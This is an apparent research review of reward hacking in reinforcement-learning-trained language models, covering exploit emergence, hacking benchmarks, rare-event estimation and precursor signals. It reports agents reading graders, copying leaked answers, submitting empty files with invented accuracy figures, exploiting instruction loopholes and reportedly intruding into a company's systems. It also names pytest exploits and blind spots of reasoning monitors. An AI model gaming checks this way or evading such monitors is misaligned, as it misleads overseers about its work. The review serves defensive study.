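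In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the published ProRL models on 3,404 questions. Four of them also worked on *ProRL*. The starting and trained models got equal numbers of attempts, mostly between 1,024 and 16,384 per question. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model missed, but missed 175 that the starting model solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead of the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested.

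### The replies of 2026

Some of the reported losses may not be real. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) re-examined nine public models at the usual limits on answer length. It found only one convincing case of a trained model starting ahead and then falling behind, and that case did not hold up after a correction for testing nine models. The length limits distort the comparison because starting models write longer answers, and cut-off answers count as wrong. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers and 2.0% of ProRL's.

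Yang then allowed 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 competition problems. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, including ProRL, fell behind their starting model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two with 7 billion parameters showed no detectable loss. So the loss of coverage is real for some models, but it isn't a general law. (*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues for something close to one, that every gain with one attempt has a price at many.)

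The losses came from a few problems. The trained model could no longer solve 2 to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, usually because it kept repeating the same wrong answer. On two problems from the same competition, the starting model succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts at each. After ProRL's training, it succeeded in 105 of 128 attempts at one and in none at the other. Behaviours with the same starting rate can therefore end up at 82% or at zero, which fits Deng and colleagues' finding that initial hacking rates poorly predict when hacking takes over.

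In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for gains that averages might hide by tracking problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

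They also trained the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. No correct solution was available to reinforce, so the updates could only make the sampled mistakes less likely, which leaves more probability for solutions the model hasn't tried. It also leaves more for exploits the model hasn't tried. (The method has to penalise failures by a fixed amount, because standard GRPO makes no update on such groups.)

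The evidence that training gives tool-using agents new abilities is weaker than it looks. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that require two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions and the starting agent solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting agent had missed, and missed one that the starting agent had solved. But on mathematics problems that the run had not trained on, the trained agent gained three and lost three, so the five gains and one loss on the search questions could easily be chance.

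### Building a strategy from parts

The best evidence that training can build something new comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters using fixed rules, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule replaces "ae" with "c", and another replaces "bc" with "a". In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one particular letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeds that limit, so the model has to merge steps. For example, it can turn "bae" directly into "a", a step that was absent from its earlier training.

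Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on easier ones. The first merged steps became common around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500, so a shorter run would have missed the change.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model that they taught to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved such problems even with 1,024 attempts.

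The string task also has an exploit. The verifier checks only the format and the final letter, so an attempt that contains a false rewriting step still earns the reward if those two are correct. The model sampled such steps, but they stayed rare under GRPO, because GRPO makes a behaviour more common only if it appears in a larger share of the successful attempts at a problem than of the failed ones. False steps stayed common under a comparison method that imitated whole successful attempts, because it copied the false steps in them too. A policy can therefore reach an exploit and still stop using it if the exploit fails more often than the honest method.

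What a model learns in training depends on the skills it already has. Models that had practised long chains of reductions learned to merge steps, while a model that had seen about as many reductions, but in shorter chains, mostly did not. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar limit. It fine-tuned models to reason only forwards from the given facts, only backwards from the goal, or in both ways. Reinforcement learning then taught the model that could do both to choose the better method for each problem. The other two improved and then levelled off, because each had only one method.

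### What the dispute means for rare exploits

If training only makes some of the starting policy's existing behaviours more likely, a developer could list the exploits that matter by sampling that policy often enough before training. If training also produces new behaviours, the list will be incomplete, because the policy could combine actions that are harmless separately into an exploit.

Suppose an exploit takes three actions: listing the files in a folder, reading the test program and writing a configuration file. If each action occurs independently in 1% of rollouts, all three occur together in one rollout in a million. Training might raise the frequency of each action to 50% because it is useful for honest work. All three would then occur together in one rollout in eight. Real actions aren't independent, but the example shows how an exploit's near-zero rate can rise before any update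 has rewarded it.

The pass@k results are also less reassuring about exploits than about solutions, because a solution usually works on one problem and an exploit may work on all of them. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used about 7,500 training problems and sampled about 150 attempts at each, or 1.1 million in total. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a particular problem on each attempt, it has only a 1.5% chance of solving it during the run. If it has the same chance of using an exploit that works on every problem, we should expect about 110 uses, even without any reinforcement. A model's failure to find a solution in 256 or 1,024 attempts is therefore weak evidence that a run won't find a general exploit.

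Sharpening can also protect against exploits. As a policy settles on a few ways of working, it samples other behaviours less often, and some exploits it could once reach may no longer be within reach. In Yang's experiment with two competition problems, a solution that had appeared in 11% of attempts disappeared entirely. But if training settles on an exploit, honest solutions can disappear in the same way.

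The evidence as a whole suggests that short training runs mostly make a model more reliable at what it can already do. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for example, a model got 29 problems right only after training, but the starting model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training added a modest improvement beyond this. A near-zero starting rate for an exploit is therefore some protection if the exploit requires knowledge that the policy lacks, but much less if the policy can already do each part of the exploit and the run is long.

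### Stepping stones

An easy exploit can make a harder one more likely. Suppose a policy uses exploit A in one rollout in 1,000, and one in 10,000 of those rollouts goes on to a more serious exploit, B. If B occurs only after A, it appears in one rollout in ten million. With 1,024 rollouts per step, we'd wait nearly 10,000 steps on average to see it.

Suppose training then reinforces A until it appears in 90% of rollouts. Even if the chance of going from A to B stays the same, B now appears in about one rollout in 11,000, or once every 11 steps. That is 900 times as often as before, even though training has not rewarded B.

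Denison and colleagues tested this idea in 2024. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they trained language-model assistants in a series of increasingly exploitable environments. The early ones allowed simple ways of gaming the task, and the last let the model interfere with the reward itself. Learning the earlier exploits made the later ones easier to discover.

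The experiment shows that such a path is possible, but a developer wouldn't normally arrange environments in this order, so it doesn't show that ordinary training follows the path. Within one environment, a full reward for A may stop the policy from moving on to B, because B can't earn any more. The path is more likely to matter if A earns only part of the reward, or if the policy later meets tasks where A no longer works. In the experiment by Clay and colleagues with a film quotation, partial credit made a rare exact answer common, which shows how a partial reward for A might lead to B.

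Since then, several studies have found that hacking spreads between tasks even without a designed series. Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless examples of reward hacking, and the models then used new hacks in new environments. Khalifa and colleagues tested models that had learned to cheat at their arithmetic game on two sets of ordinary programming problems. The models cheated there too, though less often on the harder set, and Khalifa and colleagues suggest that harder problems also make cheating more difficult. This explanation fits the idea that training on the game had changed the models' inclination more than their skill.

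These studies show that learning one exploit can raise the rate of others, but they don't show how often this brings a previously unreachable exploit within reach. To measure that, researchers would need the second exploit's rate before and after training on the first, with enough samples to detect a very low starting rate.

### Stronger models and sudden changes

Experiments in 2022 varied the capability of reinforcement learning agents by changing model size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively once its capability passed a threshold, and the true reward fell sharply.

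A gradual improvement in skill can produce a sudden change like this if an exploit takes many steps. Suppose it takes 20 steps and the agent must get every one right. An agent that gets each step right half the time completes the exploit in about one attempt in a million. One that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it in 12% of attempts. Tests of the weaker agent would give almost no warning that the stronger one could complete the exploit this often.

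More recent comparisons of language models show a less regular pattern. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The workspace contained shortcuts, including metadata that held answers and a readable checking program. Hidden checks determined whether the work was correct, and separate rules searched the records for exploits.

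In one task, the agent had to search a large log for certain identifiers, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program and found that it never opened the required machine-learning model, so it submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented accuracy figures.

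The table shows seven of the 13 models, ordered by how often they completed the standard tasks. The harder tasks had the same shortcuts but took more work to complete without them.

| Model | Success, % | Exploits on standard tasks, % | Exploits on harder tasks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
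| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Across companies, task success and hacking don't rise together. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 used exploits on the standard ones. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 share an architecture and pretraining data, but R1-Zero had reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model, while V3 mostly learned from examples. Thaman treats the difference in hacking between them as strong evidence that reinforcement learning of this kind is associated with more hacking, but notes that other parts of their later training also differ.

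Longer tasks also led to more hacking. Thaman linked tasks into chains in which each task needed the previous result. The exploit rate was low in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth task is the first that the grader scores on data the agent can't see, so Thaman suggests that agents turn to shortcuts when they can't check their own work.

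This result rests on few observations. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to about five hacks in 65 chains. Longer chains also give agents more opportunities to hack. If agents had a constant 1.7% chance of hacking each task, about 8% of five-task chains would contain a hack. That would explain a gradual rise but not the jump. The lowest rates reported for single groups of tasks, some as low as 0.3%, are also doubtful, because at the stated sample sizes a single hack should have produced a rate above 1%.

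Changing the environments reduced exploits much more clearly. Thaman restricted file access, randomised intermediate outputs, verified each step, and protected the grader behind stricter checks. Together these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The most effective single change, protecting the grader, cut the exploit rate only to 3.8%. But the models did not train in the hardened environments, so the result doesn't show how many exploits a policy would find there over a long training run.

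### Leaving the answers in an open folder

The exploits in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) require almost no skill. The benchmark consists of 89 realistic command-line tasks with an added folder called "admin", which holds the reference solution and the tests as if somebody had left them there by accident. A monitor records any access to these files. Five models from 2026 attempted the tasks under five sets of instructions, three of which appear here.

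| Model | No warning, % | General warning, % | Told not to read the folder, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 16.3 |

The general warning was that the environment might contain a vulnerability, which the agent should avoid. Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic condition, because a designer can forbid cheating without knowing what exploits exist. The warning roughly halved hacking in four models. Agents given this warning hacked more often on harder tasks, and half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the attempt.

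Some of these hacks are less serious than others. When given no warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests in one task, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. In other cases, models found gaps in the instructions. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, so it ran the solution program instead, reasoning that the rule covered reading but not running. Opus 5 was given a hint about an unnamed leak and consulted the reference solution to a password-cracking task. It said it was looking for the method, not the answer.

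The monitor detects only the planted exploits, so the true hacking rate could be higher. Stronger agents can also find exploits that no designer planted. Roth and colleagues cite reports that in July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent that can attack other computers has ways to earn a reward beyond those in the workspace and the verifier.

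### Why the strongest models can have the lowest rates

Skill alone does not determine how often a model hacks. Among the OpenAI models in Thaman's benchmark, the exploit rate rose with the success rate, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of zero, compared with 3.9% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though they completed more of the standard tasks. Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate of all 13 models.

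The Claude results show that models can become stronger without cheating more often in situations like these. Developers may have trained the models not to cheat. A stronger model can also solve more tasks honestly, so cheating would help less often. Some models may behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. The cheating rates alone don't distinguish between these explanations, which predict different behaviour on harder tasks and in unfamiliar environments.

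A low cheating rate on one test doesn't show that a model lacks the skill to cheat. Roth and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on two other benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. ImpossibleBench gives agents tests that contradict the task description, so they can pass only by cheating. Each model cheated on 78 to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four in the open-folder tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench.

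The observed rate of hacking depends on both inclination and skill, so it can fall even as skill improves. Suppose an older policy tries an exploit in 10% of rollouts and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, so it hacks in 1% of rollouts. A newer policy tries in only 1% of rollouts but succeeds in 90% of those attempts, so it hacks in 0.9%. The rate has fallen slightly even though the newer policy is nine times as likely to succeed when it tries.

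The difference matters if training later rewards the exploit. If both policies learned to try it every time, the older one would reach a hacking rate of 10% and the newer one 90%, unless their skill also changed. This can happen even when the starting rates are low. In a training run with 25,000 attempts per update, a cheating rate of 0.8% would give the verifier about 200 cheating attempts to reward at every update.

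A fall in the hacking rate also doesn't show that anyone repaired the environment. Thaman reduced exploits by changing the environments and keeping the models the same. But in the open-folder tasks, Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 30.7% to zero when the instructions changed, even though the solutions and tests stayed where a policy with a different inclination could still read them. In Thaman's standard tasks, DeepSeek-V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, so a developer who had tested only DeepSeek-V3 might have judged those environments nearly clean.

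## Estimating the chance of an exploit before it is seen

If a developer samples n rollouts from a policy before training and finds no exploits, the usual 95% upper bound on the exploit rate is about 3/n, because at that rate a sample of n rollouts would have a 5% chance of containing none. For 10,000 clean rollouts, the bound is about 0.03%. At that rate, a training run of a million rollouts would contain about 300 exploits, even if training never made them more common. To show with the same confidence that a run would contain fewer than one exploit on average, the developer would need about three clean rollouts for every rollout in the run.

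The bound also assumes that the detector never misses an exploit and that the rollouts are independent. If the detector catches only half of the exploits, the bound doubles to 6/n. Repeated attempts at the same tasks can weaken the bound further. Suppose the 10,000 rollouts are 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and an exploit works on 1% of tasks. If the policy uses the exploit in 10% of its attempts at those vulnerable tasks, the average rate is 0.1%, more than three times the bound, but there is a 37% chance that the sample includes no vulnerable tasks.

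### Importance sampling

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the general problem of estimating probabilities too small for random sampling. *Importance sampling* was the most accurate of the methods they compared on small models. It draws outputs from a second source, the *proposal distribution*, that produces the rare behaviour more often, and then corrects for the difference.

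Let P(y) be the probability that the policy writes output y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal writes it. We draw N outputs from the proposal, check each one for the exploit, give every exploit the weight P(y)/Q(y), and average:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(y_i)\,\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}$$

Here E(y) is 1 if y contains the exploit and 0 otherwise. An exploit that the proposal writes 1,000 times as often as the policy gets a weight of 1/1,000. In expectation, the average equals the policy's chance of writing the exploit, because the proposal draws y with probability Q(y), which cancels the Q(y) in the weight P(y)/Q(y) and leaves the sum of P(y) over all outputs that contain the exploit. This holds only if the proposal gives some probability to every such output that the policy could write.

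*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that searching for the worst failures reveals how a model fails, but not how probable the failures are. The weights turn such a search into an estimate of that probability.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used the method to estimate the chance of harmful answers. Their proposal distribution was the same model with a vector added to its internal activations that made it less likely to refuse. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that the rates depended heavily on wording. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million, but the highest estimate among 25 ordinary paraphrases was 28%. If exploits are as sensitive to wording, a base rate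 measured on one version of a task prompt may be useless for another.

### Why a poor proposal gives low estimates

Suppose a policy reaches an exploit by route A with probability 10⁻⁶ and by route B with probability 10⁻⁴, so B accounts for 99% of its exploits. The proposal takes route A half the time and route B with probability 10⁻⁵.

With 1,000 samples from this proposal, there is a 99% chance of never seeing route B. The estimate is then about 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times too low. In the other 1% of cases, a single sample of route B has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 10⁻², 100 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but nearly all are far too low.

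Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here p is the true rate, r is the share of the proposal's outputs that contain the exploit, and χ² measures how far the proposal's mix of exploits differs from the policy's mix. In the example, r is 50%, but χ² is about 49,000, so the variance is ten times that of plain sampling with the same number of outputs. A proposal that cheats half the time can therefore be worse than plain sampling if its mix of exploits is too different from the policy's.

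Yang and colleagues build their proposal by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty that discourages it from settling on a few ways of producing the event. For events rarer than one in ten million, such as the appearance of particular tokens, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The true probabilities were known for these simple events but wouldn't be for a complicated exploit. They also note that the observed importance weights can't guarantee that the proposal covers routes nobody has sampled. In the example, 1,000 samples that all took route A would have identical weights and look perfectly reliable.

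### A donor model for exploits

EleutherAI tried importance sampling on reward hacking, using its djinn coding problems. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to exploit flawed verifiers, saved checkpoints during training, and tried to estimate how often each checkpoint would use kinds of exploit that were not in the training examples.

The proposal came from a second copy of GPT-OSS-20B, the *donor*. EleutherAI fine-tuned the donor on problems followed by exploits, with no reasoning in between. When the donor was allowed to reason first, it still produced exploits about 34% of the time, and its reasoning generally revealed its intention to exploit. EleutherAI began the subject's reasoning with the opening words of the donor's reasoning and let the subject continue. Since the subject writes everything after the opening, the weight depends only on how probable the opening is under each model.

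The donor was fine-tuned without reasoning to keep its reasoning close to what the subject would write, and this worked fairly well. Five-word openings from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the subject, compared with −28.8 for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −44.5 for openings from a Qwen donor. The donor's openings led to an exploit 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude's.

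To check the estimates, EleutherAI also sampled the subject without any added opening, up to 64 times per problem.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 6.6 × 10⁻² |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

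At the first checkpoint, the estimate implies that a million rollouts would probably contain no exploits, while the measured rate implies about 290. The measured rate is rough because it rests on about two exploits in 10,000 attempts, but that can't explain a gap of five orders of magnitude. The last three estimates are within a factor of four of the measured rates, but they exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. The method is therefore accurate only at later checkpoints, where plain sampling finds exploits easily and the estimate isn't needed.

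The estimates look better for four of the more complicated kinds of exploit. At checkpoint 25 the estimate was 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ and the measured rate was 9.9 × 10⁻⁴, but that rate is based on only about four exploits. Earlier checkpoints produced no exploits in roughly 4,000 attempts. By the 3/n rule, this excludes only rates above 0.08%, so the estimates for those checkpoints remain untested.

EleutherAI then tested whether the trend in the estimates could predict which kinds of exploit would eventually exceed a rate of 10%. It fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used the slope as a score. Such scores are usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The donor method reached an AUC of 0.90 with the earliest cutoff and 1.00 with the second. At the second cutoff,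 the Qwen donor reached 0.82 and Claude's openings reached 0.52.

A perfect score on 16 cases is very unlikely to be luck, since a random ordering would achieve it about once in 8,000 tries. EleutherAI distrusts it because the task was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control training on unrelated data and only two from the exploit-trained model, so a high score mostly required telling a model that was learning to exploit from one that wasn't. The training and test exploits were also similar in style and format. The model learned by imitating examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the same run might or might not lead to hacking, depending on what the policy happens to sample.

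### Exploits that begin innocently

The estimates were low because the subject's reasoning often didn't mention exploiting, or mentioned it only partway through. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the subject's own exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 6, three of the four exploits had no such word. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of 56 exploits had none, and by checkpoint 44 the share had fallen to 16.7% of 192. Even then, the first such word typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning.

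Early exploits therefore mostly came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in code the flawed verifier accepted. The donor's openings talk about cheating from the start, so they cover the deliberate route, which was rare at first, and miss the accidental one. This is the same failure as in the example with routes A and B. (A model can plan an exploit without using any of the listed words, so the true share of accidents may be lower.)

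A monitor that looks for deliberate cheating in the model's reasoning would have the same blind spot. It could miss the accidental successes that training rewards first, and raise alarms only after the habit was established. The careless self-written tests that Wong and colleagues saw among their model's hacks would fit this pattern.

One way to avoid committing to a route is to keep sampling from the policy itself. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many outputs in parallel, pausing at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups by how likely they seem to reach the rare event. They then copy outputs in sparse groups, drop some in crowded ones, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

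Because every token still comes from the original model, the same samples can be reused when the definition of the event changes. Liu and colleagues tested this with a small story-writing model and a toxicity score. They set up each method for scores of at least 5, then lowered the threshold to 3. The true rate at the lower threshold was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Two methods with proposals built for the original event estimated 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, while the best version of the new method estimated 2.85 × 10⁻⁴.

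This would be useful if a reviewer discovered a new kind of exploit after the sampling finished. But the gain in efficiency depends on the grouping. In another test, the best grouping was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and random groups were about a fifth as efficient. Grouping would probably not improve efficiency for an exploit unrelated to the signal used to form the groups.

### Extrapolating from the most vulnerable prompts

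Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a given behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of the behaviour for each prompt in a small test set, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set.

The method converts each probability p to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls close to a straight line when plotted against that score, so the method fits the line and extends it. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4. Repeating that step predicts a highest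 probability of about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on Claude models and requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they always drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source.

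A small test set can lack the prompts most likely to cause a failure, even when it comes from the same source as the deployment prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain how this can happen with an experiment on extracting a password from a model. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the test set therefore described only the weaker attacks.

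Training environments can have the same problem. If one coding task in 300 still contains the published fix, a sample of 44 tasks will probably miss it, and fitting a line to the results from the other tasks will not reveal it. Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model until its forecasts are accurate, which cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment. That helps with a model about to be deployed, but reinforcement learning would keep changing the policy after the forecast.

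Reasoning models add another difficulty. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed text, which takes a single pass through the model. EleutherAI used a similar shortcut and measured the log-probability of sample exploits placed directly after the prompt. These measurements were no better than chance at predicting which exploits would emerge, with an AUC of 0.50 at the first cutoff and 0.45 at the second. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with repeated sampling, which avoids the shortcut but requires much of the computation it saved.

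### Looking for a precursor in the model

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, test whether a model in training has learned to recognise the gap between the verifier and the task, an ability they call PRIME. They don't estimate a probability. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with the three pytest exploits that Hu and colleagues studied: the early exit, the always-equal object and the configuration file.

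At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of problems with finished solutions. They asked it whether each solution solves the task, whether a limited test program would accept it, and whether there is a way it could pass while failing the task. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5. The combined PRIME score is the share of known hacks for which all three answers scored at least 4.

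The ability to judge correctness passed a set threshold around step 27, the ability to predict the verifier around step 47, and the ability to explain the exploit around step 103. Hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% around step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier, around step 124, although Beigi and colleagues call that threshold descriptive. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of rollouts were hacks, those with a high PRIME score had a hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score.

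This is good evidence that the score provides information beyond the current hacking rate, but weaker evidence that it can give a warning before the first exploit. In one printed example, the model used the always-equal object at step 40, well before it could reliably explain exploits, so a strict check of the answers might also have given an early warning. The high-scoring checkpoints may also have come later in training than the low-scoring ones. If so, the step number could account for part of the forecast.

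The model's reasoning changed in the same direction as in EleutherAI's experiment. At step 40, the model treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions and acknowledged that 11% were wrong. By step 200, the figures were 14% and 74%. Results from two quite different kinds of training therefore suggest that models often hack before they clearly understand that they are hacking.

The PRIME score can also stay high after hacking becomes uncommon. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The faster return may be due to the policy's retained ability to hack or to the remaining 3%, since hacking increases much faster from 3% than from near zero.

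They found related signals in the model's activations a few steps earlier still, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. However, they identified these signals in the model at step 200, after hacking had become dominant, and then looked for them in earlier checkpoints. A developer watching a new run wouldn't have that later model, and would need signals from a previous run to also work in the new one. Removing the signals lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected coding accuracy, so they seem to contribute to the hacking.

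A small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, found such signals less useful. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on simple mathematics, activations identified hacks almost perfectly, but so did reading the answers, because the only hack was copying a number from the prompt. This result doesn't contradict the 40-step lead, because the experiment tested detection of a crude hack in a very small model.

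### Exploits nobody has described

The methods differ in how much a developer must know about an exploit before using them.

| Method | Knowledge required |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | A check that recognises the exploit in an output |
| Donor model (EleutherAI) | The same check, and working examples of the exploit |
| Steered model (Angell and colleagues) | A judge, and examples of good and bad outputs |
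| Changed weights (Yang and colleagues) | An exact test for the event, and a score that guides training towards it |
| Parallel sampling (Liu and colleagues) | A score for the event, and a useful way to group unfinished outputs |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | A behaviour whose probability is measurable on each prompt |
| PRIME (Beigi and colleagues) | A collection of known hacks |
| SimHack (Deng and colleagues) | Earlier runs in which the exploit took over |

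An estimate for known exploits is only a lower bound on the rate of all exploits. If the known exploits have a combined probability of 10⁻⁹ per rollout and an unknown one has a probability of 10⁻⁵, a run of a million rollouts will contain about ten uses of the unknown exploit. Even a perfect estimate for the known ones would not reveal it.

Plain sampling depends least on imagination, because its check needn't describe any exploit. Djinn's secure verifier, for example, exposes any program that passes the flawed verifier but fails the secure one. A clean sample then gives the 3/n bound for every exploit that the secure verifier would catch, including those nobody has thought of. The bound doesn't cover exploits of a mistake that both verifiers share.

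When a sample does contain exploits, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, gives the approximate chance that the next rollout will contain a kind not yet seen. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of rollouts. At EleutherAI's first checkpoint, two kinds had each appeared once in about 10,000 rollouts, so the chance was roughly one in 5,000. At that rate, a million rollouts would contain about 200 exploits of unseen kinds, though the sample doesn't show what they would look like.

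## Searching an environment with more help than the policy has

Sampling a policy shows which exploits it already uses. To find exploits it doesn't use yet, auditors run another agent, the *attacker*, and tell it to earn the reward without doing the task. They may also describe exploits that worked elsewhere, show the attacker the verifier's code or let it try many times. A policy in training gets no instruction to cheat and usually can't see the verifier, so the attacker will find some exploits that the policy would never reach. Auditors still help the attacker because a training run makes far more attempts than an audit can.

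Suppose a policy tries a particular exploit once in 10,000 rollouts and succeeds in a fifth of those tries. An auditor sampling the policy would need 50,000 rollouts on average to see one success. An attacker that tries to cheat in every rollout, uses this exploit in a tenth of them and also succeeds in a fifth of those tries would need about 50. A training run with 25,000 rollouts per step would produce a successful exploit about once every two steps.

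### What each kind of help adds

Telling an attacker model to cheat makes it more inclined to do so, but it may still solve the task honestly. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three models command-line tasks that each had at least one confirmed exploit, and told them to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked in 69% of its attempts and solved the task honestly in 2%. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked in 45% and solved honestly in 42%. An auditor who used only Opus 4.6 might see several honest solutions in a row and wrongly conclude that a task had no exploit.

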